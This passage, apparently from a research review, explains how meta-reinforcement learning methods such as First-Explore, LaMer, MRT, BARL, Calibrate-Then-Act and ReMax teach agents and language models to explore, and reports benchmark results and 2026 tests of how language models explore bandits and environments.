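2. Trials with more exploration therefore earn less in total.
3. The outer loop adjusts the weights so that the agent explores less.
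4. Without exploration, the agent has nothing to exploit, so it never learns to do so, and exploring never starts to pay.

More training doesn't help, because the agent has settled on the best behaviour for an agent that can't exploit what it finds by exploring. The problem arises because the objective correctly counts the cost of exploration while the agent can't yet collect the benefit.

### First-Explore

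Norman and Clune address this by training two policies. The exploit policy takes the record of earlier exploration episodes as input and is trained to maximize reward in one further episode. The explore policy is credited when the exploit episode that follows yields more reward than the earlier ones, regardless of the reward it collects itself. Poor exploitation early in training therefore no longer discourages exploration.

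The method combines them only after training. On new tasks, it tries different numbers k of exploration episodes, exploits for the rest of each trial, and keeps the k with the highest total reward.

They tested First-Explore in three settings. The first was a bandit with 100 pulls, in which one arm always gives 0.5 and the others average 0 overall, though some are better than the 0.5 arm. The second was the dark grid with ten episodes. The third was a maze with three marked spots, which the agent navigated using simulated distance sensors. Each spot had a 30% chance of giving 1 and otherwise gave −1. The table shows the average total reward.

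| Method | Bandit | Dark grid | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-Explore | 127.7 | 2.0 | 0.47 |
| RL² | 56.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| VariBAD | not reported | 0.2 | 0 |
| HyperX | not reported | −0.2 | 0.07 |
| Thompson sampling | 123.3 | not tested | not tested |
| UCB | 116.8 | not tested | not tested |
| Random actions | 5.2 | −5.5 | −0.23 |

In four of five training runs on the bandit, RL² learned to pull only the guaranteed arm, earning exactly 50 in total. In the maze, RL² and VariBAD learned to spin in place, which avoids all the marked spots. Perfect play there would earn at most 0.64. HyperX gives the agent a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states and reduces it to zero during training, but the bonus didn't solve the problem.

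Norman and Clune also ran versions of the first two tasks in which exploring didn't require giving up reward. When the fixed arm gave 0 instead of 0.5, RL² did well, although the bandit now offered less reward overall. This supports their explanation, since the need to give up reward was the main thing that had changed. VariBAD and HyperX did very poorly on both versions of the bandit, even after tuning, so Norman and Clune left them out of the bandit results. They suggest that these two methods failed instead because they were meant for small sets of possible tasks, while the arms' means could take a wide range of values.

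First-Explore beat Thompson sampling by less than 4% on the bandit, which mainly shows that meta-training can match a good hand-written rule. The grid and maze results are stronger evidence for the method, because the other trained agents earned almost no reward there.

However, First-Explore weighs the cost of exploration only through the choice of k. The explore policy ignores reward, as an agent does in its free episodes when K is above 0, so it is not trained to prefer whichever of two equally informative experiments loses less reward. Norman and Clune warn that a robot chef trained this way might endanger people while trying a new recipe, and that penalties for unsafe actions would barely affect it. They suggest adding a safety penalty to the explore policy's own objective.

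### Several attempts at the same task

Later work complicates these results from 2023 and 2024. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* also trained an agent with no credit for later episodes, so exploring could not benefit it in training. The agent explored anyway and earned about as much reward as one trained with that credit. Its choices were random at first and became more consistent as it gathered experience, somewhat like those of Thompson sampling. If all three arms of a bandit look equally good at the start, trying any of them first sacrifices no reward on average. An agent may therefore explore in such a bandit without having learned to sacrifice reward, which RL² failed to learn.

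*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to a large language model that plays games and shops online through text. Its method, LaMer, gives the model up to three attempts at each task, stopping at the first success. After a failed attempt, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong, and it can read both the reflection and the record of the attempt when it tries again.

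LaMer doesn't declare any attempt free. It discounts later attempts by a factor γ_traj, so the return from the start of a trial is

g₀ + γ_traj·g₁ + γ_traj²·g₂,

where g_i is the return within attempt i. Suppose success earns 1 and the model has two attempts. Playing for an immediate win succeeds half of the time on each attempt. An exploratory first attempt succeeds only 20% of the time but raises the chance on the second to 90%. At γ_traj = 0.6, LaMer's default, playing to win is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.65, and exploring is worth 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.63. At γ_traj = 0.9, the values are 0.73 and 0.85. So this one number sets how much early success the model should give up in order to learn.

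Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, with LaMer and with ordinary reinforcement learning, and compared the two on the same number of attempts. LaMer's success rates were higher by 11 percentage points on the puzzle game Sokoban, 14 on MineSweeper and 19 on Webshop, a simulated online shop. Failing at these tasks does no harm and the model can start again from the same position, so the results don't show how LaMer would behave where failure does harm or can't be undone.

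### Regret over a chain of reasoning

Many language models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They may try one approach, drop it and try another, which is a form of exploration. A failed line of thought loses no reward, but the model uses computing time to produce the extra tokens, the short pieces of text that it generates one at a time. This computing happens each time someone uses the model, so it is separate from both reward lost in use and computing done in training.

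The usual training rewards only a correct final answer. Two chains with the same answer then get the same reward, even if one wandered for thousands of tokens. Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, instead treat a chain as a run of episodes, each a stretch of thought that ends when the model changes course, for example with "Wait" or "Alternatively". After each episode, they can stop the model and make it answer at once. If c_j is the chance that this answer is correct and c⋆_j is the chance for the best possible model with the same number of episodes, the regret is

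(c⋆₁ − c₁) + (c⋆₂ − c₂) + … + (c⋆_k − c_k).

Suppose c⋆ is 0.9 throughout. A model whose chances of being right after each of four episodes are 0.2, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 has a regret of 0.7. A model with chances of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9 has a regret of 2.1, although it is just as likely to be right in the end. The first model would also do better if the user stopped it after two or three episodes.

Nobody knows c⋆, so meta reinforcement fine-tuning (MRT) rewards progress. It adds to the reward for a correct answer a bonus proportional to

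c_j − c_(j−1),

the change in the chance of a correct answer during episode j. An episode needn't contain a better solution to earn the bonus. It can also rule out a wrong approach, as long as this makes a correct answer more likely.

If these bonuses were added up over one chain, they would reduce to the final chance of success minus the initial one, so it wouldn't matter when the progress came. MRT's objective avoids this by scoring each new episode separately, starting from text that the previous version of the model wrote. This rewards the model for making as much progress as it can in the next episode, but gives no direct credit for an episode that helps only several steps later.

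Qu and colleagues compared MRT with two versions of GRPO, a standard algorithm. One version rewarded only the final answer, and the other penalised long answers. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems.

| Starting model | Before training | GRPO | Length penalty | MRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 54.5% | 55.0% | 50.8% | 55.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 44.9% | 46.0% | not tested | 47.1% |

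MRT's reported improvement is two to three times that of GRPO, a difference of about one percentage point on small models that had already learned to reason. The gain in efficiency at inference is larger, with GRPO needing about 1.5 times as many tokens as MRT to reach the same accuracy. The length penalty made the first model less accurate than it had been before training, which suggests that a fixed penalty per token also discourages useful exploration.

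MRT takes extra computation in training to estimate the chance of a correct answer partway through each chain. In one version, Qu and colleagues made this estimate by completing each partial chain 20 times.

### Bayes-adaptive training for reasoning

A model that has memorised the answers to its training problems has no reason to explore. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Markovian*, prove that the usual objective always has an optimal policy that never goes back on a step. In an experiment, they limited a model to 32 tokens per answer and trained it repeatedly on the same problems. It learned to skip the reasoning and state the answer. Its accuracy on the training problems matched that of a model allowed up to 1,024 tokens, but it did badly on new ones.

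They use a small search tree to show what exploration can add. The tree has four end points, each equally likely to hold the correct answer. A policy that ignores feedback has to commit to one route, so its expected return is 1/4. A policy that can go back and remembers which end points have failed always finds the answer, so its expected return is 1. In a deeper tree, the first policy's return shrinks exponentially while the second's stays at 1.

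The second policy gets the full reward of 1 only because wrong turns don't reduce it. If each failed end point multiplied the final reward by 0.9, the policy's expected reward would be (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73)/4, or about 0.86. The policy also receives a signal when an end point is wrong. A language model working on a new problem gets no such signal, so it has to infer from its own text whether an approach has failed.

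Zhang and colleagues' training method, BARL, tries to teach this judgement. For each training problem, the model writes five chains of reasoning, and their answers become hypotheses about which answer is correct. BARL values each reasoning step by its weighted average usefulness across these hypotheses and the true answer. A hypothesis gets more weight if the model rates it as plausible at that point, and less if the rewards it implies differ from those observed so far. The model can therefore earn credit for checking a plausible but wrong answer, and it loses credit for sticking to an answer that the evidence has ruled out.

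In a toy version, the agent writes digits and has to produce a given digit three times in a row within 29 steps. The digit was 0 or 1 in training and 2 in the test. Ordinary training taught the agent to write 000 or 111, which failed in the test. BARL taught it to try a new triplet when the last one got no reward, so it usually found 222.

On four sets of mathematics problems, the gains were again small. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B as the starting model, average accuracy was 60.3% with BARL, 59.6% with a simplified version of MRT's progress bonus and 58.4% with GRPO. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, BARL averaged 0.4 points higher than GRPO but did worse on two of the four sets. With the Qwen model, BARL used up to 39% fewer tokens than the progress bonus and up to 50% fewer than GRPO.

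The untrained model showed more signs of reflection than the BARL model, although it was less accurate. Phrases such as "let me reconsider" are therefore a poor measure of exploration. Zhang and colleagues attribute BARL's advantage to exploration that yields more information per token.

### Putting a price on each check

MRT and BARL make exploration more efficient without telling the model how much a token or a delay should count against it. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) uses explicit penalties. Each action the model takes to gather information, such as looking something up or testing a piece of code, multiplies the reward for a correct answer by a discount. The model has to decide when to stop and commit to an answer.

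Ding and colleagues' simplest task has three boxes, one of which holds a prize worth 1. Opening a box to check it multiplies the final reward by γ. If one box has a probability above γ of holding the prize, the model should pick it without checking, because checking first would earn at most γ. Otherwise, the rule they use as the standard is to check the most likely box.

Suppose the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At γ = 0.5, the model should pick the first box immediately, for an expected reward of 0.6. At γ = 0.8, it should check the first box and, if that is empty, check the second, for an expected reward of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.64 ≈ 0.74. The rule is slightly off when γ is just above 0.6. At γ = 0.65, a model following the rule would check, but the best plan that starts with a check earns 0.585, less than the 0.6 from picking immediately, because one check may not reveal which box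 holds the reward.

Ding and colleagues gave this task to Qwen3-8B, with and without the probabilities, and with and without room to reason before each action.

| Condition | Followed the rule | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| No probabilities, no reasoning | 11% | 0.441 |
| No probabilities, with reasoning | 23% | 0.476 |
| Probabilities, no reasoning | 20% | 0.436 |
| Probabilities and reasoning | 94% | 0.625 |
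| The rule itself | 100% | 0.649 |

The rise from 23% to 94% is partly due to the model initially lacking the probabilities, without which no one could follow the rule. The third row is more informative, because the model had all the information it needed and still failed when it couldn't reason. Together, the results show that a small model can weigh the cost of exploring if it is given the probabilities.

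In practice, nobody supplies the odds, so Calibrate-Then-Act estimates them first and puts them in the model's instructions. One test used 1,000 factual questions, with an optional search that multiplied the reward by a factor between 0.1 and 0.65. The method asked the model how confident it was and corrected that estimate using earlier results. The correction reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.62 to 0.03.

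| Strategy | Searches | Accuracy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0% | 22.6% | 0.226 |
| Always search | 100% | 57.8% | 0.213 |
| Model decides, no estimates | 61.4% | 50.1% | 0.283 |
| Model decides, with estimates | 65.3% | 51.2% | 0.293 |

Always searching gave far more correct answers than never searching, but a slightly lower reward. With the estimates, the model searched more when the penalty for searching was small and less when it was large. Still, most of the improvement over the fixed strategies came from letting the model reason about whether to search, and the estimates added only 0.01.

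The last experiment examined whether training could replace giving the model probability estimates. The model had to read a data file whose format it could partly guess from the file's name. It could test its guesses or run its code straight away, and the amount by which each action reduced the reward varied. After reinforcement learning on the discounted reward, the model always ran a test first, regardless of the size of these reductions, and earned an average reward of 0.259. With estimated format probabilities in its instructions, the same training led to an average of 0.268, and the model adapted to the reductions. Its accuracy was slightly lower, at 99.1% compared with 99.7%, because it sometimes accepted a small risk of error to avoid a test.

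So training on an objective that counts the cost of exploration correctly doesn't guarantee that the agent will adjust to that cost. Here, a fixed habit earned nearly as much reward as adaptive behaviour, which left little incentive to learn to adapt.

### When only the best of several tries counts

Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy gradient reinforcement learning via Retrying*, obtain exploration without a bonus or a price. Their objective, ReMax, draws M actions independently from the policy and counts only the best:

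E[ max( μ(A₁), μ(A₂), …, μ(A_M) ) ],

averaged over the agent's beliefs about the mean rewards μ.

In one of their examples, one arm pays 1 and the other 0, and the agent believes with 75% probability that the second arm is the good one. For M = 1, the agent should always pull the second arm. For M = 2, pulling the same arm twice gains nothing, so the agent should spread its bets. If p is its probability of pulling the second arm, the objective is

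0.75·(1 − (1−p)²) + 0.25·(1 − p²),

which is highest at p = 0.75, with a value of 0.81. At M = 5, the best p falls to about 0.57.

The agent explores this way because the objective doesn't count the worse draws. At p = 0.75, a single pull earns 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625 on average, compared with 0.75 for an agent that always picks the likelier arm. ReMax leaves out that loss of 0.125, whereas a Bayes-optimal agent would accept it only in return for enough later reward. ReMax also doesn't account for how many rounds remain.

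Even so, ReMax can lead to low regret. In this example, its choice for M = 2 is the same as Thompson sampling's. Once the agent knows which arm is better, the best policy is to pull that arm every time, whatever M is, so exploration stops by itself. In simulations with 10 arms and 1,000 rounds, ReMax had about as much regret as UCB and Thompson sampling. Nishimori and colleagues don't claim it is better than either.

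For larger problems, M can take values between whole numbers. On a set of simplified Atari games, the ReMax algorithm beat a standard one that uses an exploration bonus, and it worked best with M between 1.2 and 1.4. Similar objectives are common in training language models to reason, where a model may get credit if any of K answers is correct. These objectives usually treat the reward for each answer as fixed and known, while ReMax also averages over the agent's uncertainty about rewards. Ignoring wrong attempts is reasonable for a mathematics problem with an automatic checker, because they only use computing time, but it wouldn't be reasonable if each attempt were a treatment for a different patient.

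### Exploring within a conversation

These methods all change a model's training or instructions, and tests from 2026 suggest that many language models don't explore well without such changes. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), a model had to give a task to one of two other agents in each of 50 rounds, and one agent was better than the other. Over 30 runs, UCB mostly chose the better agent and occasionally checked the other. Like the greedy learner with two arms, the language models usually settled on one agent within the first few rounds and stayed with it, and in many runs it was the worse one.

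In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) found that the names of the options can matter more than the rewards. Their bandits had three arms, with rewards of 75, 50 and 25. The rewards had no noise in the results below, so trying each arm once was enough to find the best. They named the arms with random codes or with the labels "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest", which were either correct or swapped. The table shows regret in a clothing recommendation task, where 1 means choosing the worst arm every time.

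| Model | Random codes | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.47 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| UCB, which can't read labels | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

With random codes, two of the three models did about as well as UCB. With swapped labels, OLMo chose the worst arm in every round. A correct label saves the model the reward it would lose by exploring, but a wrong label does the same harm as a wrong prior. Gemini mostly ignored the labels in this comparison, but its regret rose to 0.56 when the names were real clothing descriptions that pointed to the wrong choice.

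Austin and colleagues also subtracted 100 from every reward, which leaves the gaps between rewards, and therefore regret, unchanged. The models explored much more when the rewards were negative. They may have learned from ordinary text that a positive score is good enough. This reaction isn't necessarily irrational, since a Bayesian agent that expected rewards near zero would also explore more after a score of −50 than after one of 50. But it depends on an assumption that wasn't in the task description.

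None of the three models in the table is among the strongest of 2026, so larger models may do better. Each result is also an average of only 10 runs.

Language models can also explore too little when exploring carries no penalty. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), models had up to 100 steps to look around an environment before they received a task, much as in a trial with K above 0. They missed many of the important places and objects, and their poor exploration sometimes made them less successful at the task than if they had started on it directly. One explanation, from *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026), is that designers usually optimise these agents to finish a given task in as few steps as possible, which gives them little reason to learn anything about their surroundings that the task doesn't require.
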